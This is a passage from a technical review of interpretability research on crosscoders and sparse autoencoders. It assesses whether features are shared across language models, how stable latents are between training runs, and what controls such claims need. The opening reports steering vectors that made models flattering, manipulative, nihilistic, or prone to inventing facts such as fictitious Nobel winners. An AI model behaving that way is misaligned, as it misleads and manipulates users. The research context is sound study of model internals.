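The translated vectors worked. The flattery vector made Qwen excessively agreeable, much as the original had with Llama, and the vector for invented facts made both models name fictitious Nobel Prize winners. The evil vector produced nihilistic answers in Llama and manipulative ones in Qwen.

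The flattery vector, an average of ten shared latents, produces flattery in Qwen. That would be unlikely if joint training had paired unrelated directions. But this is evidence about the shared section as a whole more than about any one latent. The ten latents include ones for sarcasm, business letters, informal blogs and marketing copy, and one or two could be mismatched without anyone noticing. The evidence is also only a handful of example responses. Repeating the procedure with ten randomly chosen shared latents would show how much of the effect depends on choosing the right ones.

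### Opposite directions in networks trained from scratch

Llama and Qwen come from different developers and differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* makes a more controlled comparison between a dense network and a mixture of experts trained separately on the same text. A standard crosscoder classed many latents as shared even though each latent's decoder vectors for the two models were nearly at right angles. The paper suggests that the standard objective "overestimates shared structure" when the models' activations differ substantially.

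That may well be true, but the right angles are weak evidence for it. Networks trained from scratch have different coordinates, so a crosscoder that found only true common features could give the same result.

The paper then switched to a crosscoder in which some latents are reserved as shared and have the same decoder vector in both networks. This suits a base model and its fine-tuned version, but there is no reason to expect a feature to have the same direction in separately trained networks, and the design forces it to. The reserved latents had cosines near 1, as the design requires. The other latents classed as shared did not have high cosines, and some were close to −1.

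Chance would almost never produce exactly opposite directions, but the reserved latents may. Suppose a feature has direction (1, 0) in one network and (0, 1) in the other. A reserved latent can only add the same vector to both, and the best compromise is the average, (0.5, 0.5). A second latent can then correct the result by adding (0.5, −0.5) in the first network and (−0.5, 0.5) in the second. Its decoder vectors have equal lengths and opposite directions, so it counts as shared with a cosine of −1, but it represents only the first latent's error. The paper doesn't test this, and there may be other explanations.

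Of the final crosscoder's latents, 18,940 (about 82%) were shared, 3,226 were exclusive to the dense network and 910 were exclusive to the mixture of experts. These counts depend on where the paper drew the boundaries. It counted relative norms from 0.3 to 0.7 as shared, a wider range than the 0.4 to 0.6 that Minder and colleagues used, and the latents did not fall into three clear groups. The penalty on the reserved latents also had to be about 0.7 times the normal rate, well above the 0.1 to 0.2 that had worked for fine-tuned models. The latents exclusive to the dense network were active less often than the shared ones, the opposite of what the scarcity account predicts. So the lessons from comparing a model with its fine-tuned version don't fully apply to networks trained separately.

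### Dictionaries trained separately

If joint training were the only source of shared latents, separately trained dictionaries would show no correspondence. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for correspondence between existing dictionaries for pairs of related models. They ran the same text through both models and matched each latent in one dictionary with the latent in the other whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

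Lan and colleagues then compared how the matched latents' decoder vectors were arranged in the two spaces. Each model has its own coordinates, so they used measures that don't change when either space is rotated. One of these, SVCCA, finds corresponding combinations of directions in the two spaces and averages their correlations. For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the same latents at random. A second measure, which compares the distances between latents within each space, gave only 0.195, but random pairing gave almost zero.

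The dictionaries were trained separately, so joint training can't have produced this agreement. But the agreement covers only part of each dictionary. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose top tokens shared no keyword, and cases where several latents matched the same partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs. The random pairings used the latents that survived this filter, so they show that the matching carries information, but not that the surviving latents are typical of the whole dictionary.

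The scores also depend heavily on the dictionaries. Lan and colleagues compared two dictionaries that were trained on the same small model with different seeds. The average score between matching layers was only 0.376, which is lower than the score for two different Gemma models, probably because these dictionaries had much less training. A low score between two models may therefore reflect poor dictionaries more than different features.

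These results suggest that crosscoders find common features but count them unreliably. Results from dictionaries trained separately on each model support a common core of features, but not the claim that two models share 82% or 99% of their features. The 20% and 82% figures don't necessarily contradict each other, because Lan and colleagues' filter excludes many pairs that a crosscoder would count, and separate dictionaries can divide the same features differently. But neither kind of study shows which figure is closer to the truth.

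### Controls that could settle the question

The following table lists five controls that could separate the common features a crosscoder finds from those its training imposes, and who has run them.

| Control | What it would expose | Who has run it |
|---|---|---|
| Pair A's activations on one text with B's activations on another | Shared latents that arise without any common input | None of the crosscoder studies above, apparently |
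| Train on two networks with random weights | Shared latents that come from the text alone | None of the crosscoder studies above, apparently |
| Train on two copies of one model | Exclusive latents that reflect no difference | None of the crosscoder studies above, apparently |
| Use artificial data with known features | Both kinds of error | Mishra-Sharma and colleagues; Jiralerspong and Bricken |
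| Let each model select its latents alone | Shared latents that really follow only one model | Ognev and colleagues |

The simplest control is probably to shuffle the texts, so that model A is given a recipe while model B is given a contract. Their activations would then have almost nothing in common, so a crosscoder that only discovers common features should find hardly any. Researchers could use the fraction of latents that still come out as shared as a baseline and subtract it from the fraction they get with matched texts.

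Work on other similarity measures shows why the floor has to be measured. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) applied eight such measures to image networks after shuffling which images went together. Three returned to zero, as they should, but five didn't. One of those five, Bures similarity, still gave 0.26 to 0.29, and it gave 0.38 for a trained network and an untrained one of the same design. Without these controls, a reader could easily mistake a score of 0.38 for a sign of common structure.

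Random networks test for a different problem, which is that a crosscoder may find shared features only because both models read the same text. Even a network that has learned nothing responds differently to different words. Heap and colleagues, cited by Lan and colleagues, found interpretable latents in transformers with random weights, mostly ones that respond to a single token. A crosscoder trained on two such networks might well find shared latents for common words.

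Lan and colleagues ran a partial version of this control. They compared dictionaries for Pythia-70m with dictionaries for a copy whose weights they had randomized, apart from the layer that converts tokens into vectors. The similarity was very low. Only about 1% of the pairs passed their filter, though the figure was only 2–4% for dictionaries they had trained in the same way on intact models. Because they compared a trained network with an untrained one, the result shows that the trained network's latents reflect more than the text, but not how many latents two untrained networks would share. If a crosscoder for two untrained networks classed half of its latents as shared, a result of 82% for two trained ones would be much less impressive.

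## Whether the shared features survive a change of dictionary

A crosscoder comes from one training run, and another run could split the same activations into different latents. This would matter less if some latents appeared in every dictionary, because claims about two models could then rest on those. Peng and colleagues give the best argument that many latents should do so. They argue that a model can have one correct list of features even though real dictionaries disagree, because each dictionary recovers mainly the features that are common in its training text.

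### When only one dictionary fits

Peng and colleagues assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of a few directions from a fixed list:

$$\mathbf{a}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,\mathbf{v}_i .$$

The list has $M$ directions $\mathbf{v}_i$, each with a strength $z_i(x)$ that is never negative. At most $K$ of the strengths are above zero for any text $x$. The directions must also be distinct enough that different sparse combinations never give the same vector. Peng and colleagues call the features on such a list atomic.

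Their uniqueness theorem also requires the possible texts to be "rich", meaning that every set of $K$ features occurs together in some texts, with strengths that vary freely. Under these assumptions, no dictionary that reproduces every vector exactly can use fewer than $K$ latents per text. The only such dictionary with $M$ latents and at most $K$ active per text is the true one. Any such dictionary with fewer than $M$ latents must use at least $2K$ of them for some texts.

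Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. One word for the pair would save effort until they had to describe a tree alone, when they would need a second word meaning "without the sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are better once both situations occur. The earlier example in the plane, where the axes and the diagonals fit equally well, doesn't contradict the theorem because it had only two activation vectors, far too few to be rich.

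The assumptions are demanding, because real dictionaries always leave some reconstruction error and real features don't combine freely. For example, a feature for the word "short" never occurs without the feature for words that start with S. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't prove that atomic features exist, and that its strong conclusion could be a reason to doubt the assumption behind it.

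### What a smaller dictionary should recover

Real dictionaries are probably much smaller than the full list, so Peng and colleagues prove a second result, the recovery principle. It concerns a dictionary of $m$ latents, with $m$ below $M$, whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible. Number the features from most to least common, and let $p_i$ be the fraction of training texts that contain feature $i$. The dictionary recovers feature $i$, in both direction and activation, if

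$$p_i \ge C\,(p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + \dots + p_M),$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. So a feature has to be common compared with everything that the dictionary has no room for. The proof assumes that the dictionary's limit on active latents equals the true $K$, which nobody knows for a real model, and that no feature always brings another with it. A separate version for hierarchies relaxes the last condition. It guarantees latents that are active on the right texts, though not their exact directions.

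The principle leads to three predictions. Many latents in a small dictionary should recur in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the latents for features common in both sets of texts. And if a general latent splits into specific ones as the dictionary grows, the general latent should return in a still larger dictionary.

None of these predictions is quantitative. If the frequencies follow a power law, with $p_i$ proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$ and $\alpha$ above 1, the number of features guaranteed by the theorem grows with dictionary size $m$ as $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 2$, quadrupling the dictionary size only doubles that number. In simulations, dictionaries recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees. The theory therefore predicts that some latents persist, but a low rate of persistence would not have refuted it.

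### The tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search. They trained TopK dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million of these vectors, and counted two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

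In dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the Gemini latents and 69.4% of the Nemotron latents had a match in each of the five larger dictionaries. When Peng and colleagues compared activations instead of directions, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. They also retrained three of the Gemini dictionaries with new seeds.

| Latents in the Gemini dictionary | Matched after retraining with a new seed | Matched in every larger dictionary |
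|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

Peng and colleagues' headline figure of about 70% thus comes from the most favorable of these three sizes. With 32,768 latents, a new seed alone leaves almost half the dictionary unmatched, and requiring matches in both larger dictionaries lowers the matched share only a little further. The theory can accommodate this because its guarantees don't cover rare features, and a larger dictionary contains more of them. In the three largest dictionaries Peng and colleagues could test, a persistent latent was more common than a non-persistent one in 80–92% of random pairs. That fits the recovery principle, but common patterns also provide more training signal, so other theories might predict the same result.

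To test the effect of training data, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries with 16,384 latents on five mixtures of datasets. Any two dictionaries for the same model shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the overlap was at most 15% and usually about 1%, so similarity between the mixtures doesn't seem to explain the overlap between dictionaries. But eight of the ten pairs of mixtures shared at least one dataset, and the 26% to 59% range would probably be lower if none had.

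The third prediction bears directly on absorption. In the Gemini dictionary with 512 latents, the latent for words starting with A was active on 96% of test words starting with "ab". With 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent was active on only 24% of them, because a separate "ab" latent was active instead. With 131,072 latents, it was active on 95%. However, the largest dictionary also allowed four times as many active latents as the middle one. The drop disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries the same limit, so the limit on active latents may matter more than dictionary size.

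All these tests compare dictionaries for the same model, so they show only that each model has recurring latents. An appendix also compares the two models with each other, using the dictionaries with 131,072 latents. It matches latents by how strongly their activations correlate over 89 million texts. About 11,000 pairs (8% of each dictionary) had a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (21%) had a correlation of at least 0.5. The matches include latents for trade tariffs and for half-angle identities in trigonometry.

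Joint training can't have produced these matches, because each dictionary was trained on only one model. But the 8% doesn't measure how much the two models have in common, because two dictionaries of this size for the same model would probably also fall well short of a complete match. Peng and colleagues don't report that baseline. They suggest that all models may draw on one list of "platonic" atoms, but the evidence so far is matches among a minority of latents in two models. They leave the residual streams of ordinary language models, which crosscoders usually compare, to future work.

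### Which latents come back

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries on the residual stream at one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at a time. The runs used the same text in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. For each latent in one dictionary, the researchers counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a match, meaning a latent whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

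They then set groups of latents to zero and measured the damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Unstable latents are active on only 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage.

The two groups also respond to different things. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents mostly concern spelling, such as words starting with "Tor", while those of stable latents more often concern phrases and grammar, such as "no longer" and similar negations. The word "phrase" appeared in 32% of the descriptions of stable latents and 4% of the descriptions of unstable ones.

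Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. The fraction of latents that were stable fell sharply compared with the trained network, although many latents still had descriptions that correctly predicted where they were active. This is encouraging for comparisons between models because it suggests that text alone produces few latents that recur.

Unstable latents can reflect real structure in a network. Suppose a network represents twenty features as directions in a single plane. Many different sets of directions cover the plane about equally well, so each run can produce a different set. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial example with 80 features in general positions and 20 in a plane. Their dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a latent for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. *From Plato to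 Aristotle* (2026) describes the general situation, in which reordering or rescaling a dictionary's latents changes nothing and mixing latents that are active together may change very little.

GPT-2 shows some signs of the same pattern. The main directions covered by the unstable latents in one run also fit the unstable latents of other runs well. But the region they cover is large, with an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500, or 59–65% of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. A random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of the squared length of a typical vector. Saying that two dictionaries agree on such a region is therefore a much weaker claim than saying that they agree on a direction.

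### Whether more data helps

Training on more text is an obvious way to try to make latents more stable. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. They matched encoder and decoder vectors separately, as in the earlier studies of seeds. The table shows how often a latent in Gemma 2 2B had the same partner in both matchings, and how often both cosines were also above 0.7.

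| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, cosines also above 0.7 | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, cosines also above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, when most latents were still far from their final directions. A crosscoder's reconstruction error therefore cannot be used to predict whether its latents would recur.

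The main results don't include a second dictionary trained on 500 million tokens, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining disagreement comes from a lack of data. The runs may also have started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different. If the runs did share starting weights, the figures for independent runs could be lower.

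Ghosh and colleagues also prove that dictionaries trained on more and more data converge on the same latents if, among other conditions, there is a single best dictionary and training finds it. The uniqueness theorem suggests when a single best dictionary might exist, but it doesn't show that training will find it. The convergence proof doesn't cover training that settles into a different local optimum each time.

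Other results also show that more training data makes features more stable, up to a point. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 15% of the latents it labeled were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, however, the unstable fraction leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

A larger dictionary may help less than Peng and colleagues hope. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) applied the seed test to transcoders, which learn a dictionary that predicts a layer's output from its input. In a transcoder with a million latents, only about 22,000 recurred, and in most configurations more than half of the recurring latents just copied individual neurons in the model. A latent can therefore recur for reasons that have little to do with atomic features. Residual streams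 and embeddings have no such neurons to copy, so the result may not apply to them.

Changing the training method can also reduce the disagreement between dictionaries. When Gerasimov and colleagues used the L1 penalty, fewer than 1% of latents were unstable, but the reconstruction was worse. Their JumpReLU dictionary, which learns a separate activation threshold for each latent, explained 90.2% of the variance with 3.8% of latents unstable, compared with 11.8% for a TopK dictionary that explained as much variance. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) made dictionaries for an image model more consistent by replacing the encoder with a search for the best sparse combination for each input.

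### Why the overlap figures differ

Two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents, while Peng and colleagues found an 87% match between seeds for their Gemini dictionaries. Size explains part of the gap, since the Llama dictionaries had 131,000 latents and the Gemini ones had 4,096. The criteria for a match also differ. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes the two common ones. The looser one requires only that a latent's decoder vector have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with some decoder vector in the other dictionary. The stricter one, which produced the 30% figure, also checks the encoder vectors.

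Even the stricter criterion allows different directions to match, because a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees. In the earlier example in the plane, each axis has a cosine of 0.707 with one of the diagonals. The two dictionaries would match completely by the looser test, yet crosscoders built on them gave different counts of shared latents. A complete match at this threshold therefore doesn't guarantee that two dictionaries yield the same shared features.

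The measured overlap also depends on whether one counts each latent equally or weights it by how often it is active. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, unstable latents made up 10% of the dictionary but less than 5% of all activations, because they are rarely active. The overlap between seeds is low when counted by latent, but that count exaggerates how differently two dictionaries describe a typical text.

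Two dictionaries can differ in their individual directions and still cover the same region of activation space. Covering the same region may be enough for some purposes, such as removing a topic from a model's activations. But a claim that two models share a particular latent requires that latent's direction to recur across dictionaries.

### The test a two-model claim needs

These results suggest a test for any claim that a crosscoder has found a common feature.

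1. Train the crosscoder several times from independent starting weights, with different dictionary sizes and on different texts.
2. Match the latents between runs. Each latent has a decoder vector for each model, and both vectors should match, along with the inputs on which the latent is active.
3. Keep only the latents that come back in every run and have a relative decoder norm near 0.5 each time.

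Changing the seed, the dictionary size, or the texts exposes a different mistake in each case. New seeds remove latents that reflect an arbitrary choice among equally good dictionaries. Larger dictionaries can separate features that a smaller one merged to save space, and new texts can separate features that happened to occur together. The invented rental-contract latent, which mixed formal language with numbered clauses, might return with every seed but would be much more likely to split if the new texts included formal letters without numbered clauses.

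A handful of runs is enough to remove most of the unreliable latents. A latent with a 50% chance of reappearing in any one run has a 3% chance of appearing in all of five new runs, while a latent with a 95% chance per run has a 77% chance. A more lenient rule, such as four runs out of five, would lose fewer reliable latents.

The dictionaries being compared have to start from independent weights. *Aligned Training* reports that one earlier method appeared stable because of a shared initialization. This may also explain the result in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), which retrained single-model dictionaries for PaliGemma 2, a Google model for images and text, with a new seed and data order. The average cosine similarity between old and new latents was 0.93, but more than 99.5% of latents had their best match at the same index, which would almost never happen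 if both runs had started from unrelated random weights.

Retraining the dictionary can show that a shared feature arose by chance, but it can't expose a bias that would recur in every run, such as the preference for shared latents that Jiralerspong and Bricken describe. The test therefore also needs controls such as shuffled texts.

No published study seems to have run the whole test on a crosscoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken came closest by checking two latents over five runs, but each latent was exclusive to one model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) checked its latents by steering and by removing them, and found almost no false differences in a control where the models did not meaningfully differ. These checks are useful for studying differences between models, but they don't show which shared latents would reappear in a new dictionary.

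*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) has the most relevant figures for shared latents, from comparing a joint dictionary for three image models with a separate dictionary for each. At a cosine threshold of 0.5, which is looser than usual, 38% of the joint dictionary's latents had a match in one model's separate dictionary, and 23% and 26% had matches in the other two. All three figures are well above chance, but the paper doesn't compare the joint dictionary with a second one, and two separate dictionaries for the same model might not have agreed much better.

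The full test would take a lot of compute, but there may be versions that take less. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and used the most reproducible ones to initialize a new dictionary. After brief training, it reconstructed activations about as well as the original. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* uses six measurements of each latent from a single run to predict which latents will recur. If either method works for crosscoders, researchers could first select the features most likely to survive, then use their retraining runs to check those.

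## Whether a shared feature does the same work in each language model

A latent that reappears after retraining is more trustworthy, but it still describes only when something is active in two models, not what effect it then has. Ognev and colleagues come closest to testing both for language models. They trained one dictionary for four models, labeled some of its latents, and compared the latents' labels and effects across the models.

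### One dictionary for four models

The models are Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, which come from four developers and have four different tokenizers. SharedSAE, the method, gives each model its own encoder and decoder but a common numbering of 32,768 latents, so a given number should stand for the same thing everywhere. In one version of the dictionary, latent 8319 was active on the word "free" in all four models. Training repeats three steps:

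1. Each model's encoder computes its own activation for every latent on the same stretch of text.
2. Half of the time, the models jointly select 128 latents by adding up their activations, after rescaling so that no model dominates. The rest of the time, one model picked at random makes the selection for all four.
3. Each decoder reconstructs its own model's activation vector from the selected latents. It must also do so using the other models' activations of those latents.

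The second step lets researchers use the dictionary when only one model is running. It also gives better evidence than the single activation per latent in a standard crosscoder, because latents can be selected separately for each model and researchers can count how often the selections match.

The common dictionary is nearly as accurate as separate dictionaries. When features were selected for each model separately, it explained 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations on average, or 96.6% of what separate dictionaries achieved. A standard crosscoder trained on the same text explained 57.4%, partly because it did very badly on Gemma. Ognev and colleagues also replaced each model's activations with the reconstruction and ran the rest of the model. On a scale from 0 (the reconstruction is no better than a constant average vector) to 1 (predictions are as good as normal), SharedSAE scored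 0.957 and separate dictionaries scored 0.963.

When latents are selected separately for each model, about 59 of the 128 selected on a typical token are the same in all four models, compared with about 3 expected by chance. A typical latent's activations have a correlation of 0.785 between two models, compared with 0.43 when the researchers trained separate dictionaries and matched their latents afterwards. On Wikipedia articles, which were not in the dictionary's training data, the correlation was still 0.72. Almost no latents were specific to one model. Ognev and colleagues checked the raw encoder responses of the strongest candidates and found only 24 that responded in one model alone, 21 of them in Gemma.

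The training objective produces some of this agreement. In an earlier and smaller run, removing the requirement to reconstruct each model's activations from the others' lowered the typical correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. Two separate dictionaries for the same Qwen model had a correlation of only 0.77, slightly lower than SharedSAE reached between different models, because separate dictionaries divide the same activations differently.

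### Labels transfer better than effects

To test whether the latents mean the same thing in each model, Ognev and colleagues had a language model write a short description of each of 100 latents. They scored the descriptions with *FADE* (2025), a framework that checks a description against a latent's activations and its effect on the output. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains how FADE's four measures work. For three of them, a second language model judges whether a text fits the description, and the calculation leaves out borderline cases.

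| Measure | What it tests | Average score after transfer | Correlation between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether text written to fit the description activates the latent more than random text does | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Responsiveness | Whether existing text that fits the description activates the latent | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Purity | Whether the description separates texts that activate the latent from texts that don't | 0.40 | 0.92 |
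| Faithfulness | Whether steering with the latent makes the model write text that fits the description | 0.21 | 0.37 |

The two columns cover different sets of latents. The average scores include only the 17.2% of latents whose description reached a clarity of at least 0.9 in one or more models, while the correlations include latents with good and bad descriptions. Another way of choosing descriptions takes the clearest of four written from each model's own examples. With that method, 30% of latents met the clarity threshold, and the correlation was 0.46 for faithfulness and still around 0.9 for the other three measures.

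Descriptions of latents from the separate dictionaries passed the same threshold in only 4% to 10% of cases, so the small number of clear labels doesn't show that sharing made the latents harder to interpret. With so few clear labels, however, the average scores describe only about 17 of the 32,768 latents. The high correlations also partly reflect descriptions that fail in every model, since a latent whose description is useless in all four models raises the correlations just as a well-described latent does.

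The first three measures are one piece of evidence because they all depend on which texts activate a latent. The earlier results had already shown that a latent responds to much the same texts in every model, so one description should score about equally well in all of them. Faithfulness is the only measure that involves what the latent does, and its correlation is less than half as high.

Ognev and colleagues write that their results "do not establish latent-level causal equivalence", but the low correlation between the models' faithfulness scores doesn't establish that the models detect the same things and use them differently either. Faithfulness scores depend on sampled text and a language model's judgment, so they are probably noisy. If two measurements of the same latent in the same model had a correlation of only 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 between models would show up as 0.4. The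 study apparently has no repeated measurements to show how much noise lowers the correlation.

A second pair of measures, an input score and an output score, points to the same problem. The input score is meant to capture how well a latent tracks what the model is reading, and the output score how well the latent promotes related words in what the model writes. Between models, the input scores had a correlation of 0.52 and the output scores 0.48. The models agree so well on what activates each latent that precise scores should give a far higher correlation for input than for output. The two correlations are nearly equal, which suggests that the scores are too rough to show how much less the models agree on how a latent is used than on what activates it.

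### What happens when researchers activate the same latent

Ognev and colleagues also compared effects directly, since scores for how well a label fits compare them only indirectly. They took 280 latents, added each one's direction to each model's activations at four times its typical strong level, and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with 0 for mismatched latents. The true agreement is probably higher, because the comparison counts only identical strings. For example, a latent for layers of rock promoted "sedimentary" and "stratigraphic" in Gemma and the equivalent Chinese words in Qwen.

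They then steered all four models with 12 labeled latents and had a panel of language models judge the resulting text. The judges were not told which latent had been used. Steering at a latent's natural strength raised the share of texts containing the labeled concept by 16 to 22 percentage points. Doubling the strength raised it by 30 to 42 points over the unsteered rate but made the writing less coherent. Random latents of the same strength changed the share by at most 4 points. These results agree with Jiralerspong and Bricken's transfer of steering vectors from Llama to Qwen, and the experiment has better controls.

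Some of the latents, including those for the names of months and for the years in citations, had no effect on the topic of the text at any strength. They are good detectors in all four models, so their labels transfer, but the labels don't indicate how the latents affect output. This lack of effect isn't a difference between the models. A latent that recognizes the name of a month may help a model work out a date without making it write about months, and it could do this in all four.

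The results on broad topics are also less surprising than they look, because the researchers recorded activations about 85% of the way through each model, where few layers are left to do anything complicated. A direction for geology that late in the network will tend to raise the probability of geological words almost regardless of what the remaining layers do. Models could differ much more in how they use latents from the middle of the network, where most crosscoder studies record. Most of the 280 latents also came from a search for widely used latents with high correlations between models, so they should agree better than average.

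The strongest functional result comes from a test of all the latents together. Ognev and colleagues encoded a text with one model, decoded the latents into a second model's activations, and let the second model finish the prediction. On the scale from 0 to 1 described above, this scored 0.94 on average, while the second model's own latents scored between 0.95 and 0.97. The later layers of one model can evidently use information from another. But the predicted probabilities differed from the second model's normal ones about twice as much as they did with its own latents. Also, a few latents with the wrong effect would barely change an average over everything the model predicts.

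### Adding a new model to a finished dictionary

If labels carry over to new models, nobody needs to label a new dictionary for each one. Ognev and colleagues tested this by attaching more models to a trained dictionary while keeping its latents and their descriptions fixed. For each new model, they trained only an encoder and a decoder, guided by the latents that the original models had selected on the same text.

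They first left out each of the four models in turn, trained a dictionary on the other three, and attached the fourth. On average, the late arrivals reached 98% of the explained variance of their own separate dictionaries. The method also worked for three models from outside the original group:

- *Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct*, a fine-tuned version of one of the four, matched its separate dictionary (100.6%).
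- *Hunyuan-1.8B*, a transformer from a fifth developer, did too (101%).
- *Qwen3.5-2B*, which replaces ordinary attention with a different mechanism in three out of every four blocks, reached 97%.

The researchers closely examined six latents, including one for praise and one for hedged statements. For all six, the new models responded to the same passages as the original four.

This is a practical gain, and it answers one objection to SharedSAE, because the new models had no influence on the dictionary. But their encoders learned to imitate the original selections, so the result shows that each new model contains the information needed to predict when a latent is active, not that the model uses it.

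### A transformer and a Mamba model

The models discussed so far are mostly transformers, which may have similar circuits because they have similar parts. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compares a transformer, Pythia-160M, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention heads. Mamba instead keeps a running summary of the text, called its state, and updates it at every token. The two models share a tokenizer and a training dataset, so they differ mainly in architecture.

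Wang and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder on every layer of Pythia and Mamba. For each Pythia latent, they searched all the Mamba latents for the one whose activations correlated best with it over a million tokens. They then repeated the search with a second Pythia trained from another seed, and with a second set of autoencoders for the original Pythia.

| What the Pythia latents were matched with | Average best correlation |
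|---|---|
| New dictionaries for the same Pythia | 0.806 |
| A Pythia trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random dictionaries | Below 0.2 |

Most comparisons between models lack these baselines. Retraining the dictionaries alone lowers the average from a perfect 1 to 0.806. Retraining the model as well lowers it by a further 0.08, and changing the architecture by only 0.04. The real effect of architecture could be a little larger, because Mamba has twice as many layers, which gives each Pythia latent twice as many possible matches.

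Most highly correlated latents are simple ones, such as those that respond to one word or punctuation mark. Pairs of latents for more abstract themes tend to have correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, even when both latents clearly concern the same theme, because each responds most strongly to different examples of it. Wang and colleagues therefore couldn't identify any feature that only one architecture had. They warn that crosscoders could also misclassify a shared theme as two latents, each exclusive to one model.

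They then looked for Mamba's version of the induction circuit. In the earlier example of "Dursley", split into "D", "urs" and "ley", a transformer's induction head looks back from the second "D" to "urs", where an earlier head has left a note that the preceding token was "D". Mamba has no heads to look back with, and it does the following:

1. At "ley", a short convolution, which mixes each token with the three before it, combines "D" with "urs".
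2. Layer 17 adds the combination to its state, which later tokens pass along.
3. When "D" appears again, the model uses it to retrieve "urs" from the state.

Wang and colleagues gathered causal evidence by running the model on a repeated sequence and on a copy with one token changed. They then moved internal values from the second run into the first, letting them affect the output only along chosen paths. Replacing the state of layer 17 lowered the score of the correct token most. Layer 20 had a weaker effect, and most other layers had almost none. Among the inputs to layer 17's state, only the one that came one token after "urs" mattered much, and within that input both "D" and "urs" mattered.

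Transformers and Mamba both join two neighboring tokens, store the pair and look it up by its first token. Wang and colleagues call this the same algorithm, though they acknowledge that their comparison of the circuits is qualitative. Mamba stores the pair one token later than a transformer does, for reasons they could not explain. The delay might matter in unusual texts. If "D" came again directly after "urs", Mamba would have to store the pair and look it up at the same token, whereas a transformer would already have stored it.

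The interventions in the circuit comparison replaced whole states and inputs, not individual latents, so they don't show that the two induction circuits are built from the matched latents. A researcher would need to show this to argue from a shared latent to a shared circuit.

### Whether a different layer means a different mechanism

In Pythia and Mamba, matching latents tend to sit at the same relative depth, so a latent from layer 5 of Pythia's 12 usually has its best match around layer 10 of Mamba's 24. Two larger coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, are much less alike. *What, Where, and How* compares them on 58 Python concepts and 57 Rust concepts, such as loops and import statements.

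Its method uses neurons instead of latents. For each concept, such as the `for` loop, it runs the model on many prompts that contain a real instance of the concept and on others where the keyword appears only in a comment, a string or a variable name. It counts the neurons that are active throughout the first set but not throughout the second. The share of such neurons measures how much of the model's response is to the concept and not just to the keyword.

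Qwen and DeepSeek were moderately similar in which concepts had the most dedicated neurons, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the share of dedicated neurons peaked around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen, and around layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. Qwen's peak is about two thirds of the way through the network and DeepSeek's about a fifth, so the different number of layers can't explain the difference.

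A circuit can sit deeper in one model than in another and still take the same intermediate steps. The peak layer gives no information about those steps, so a difference in depth doesn't establish a difference in mechanism.

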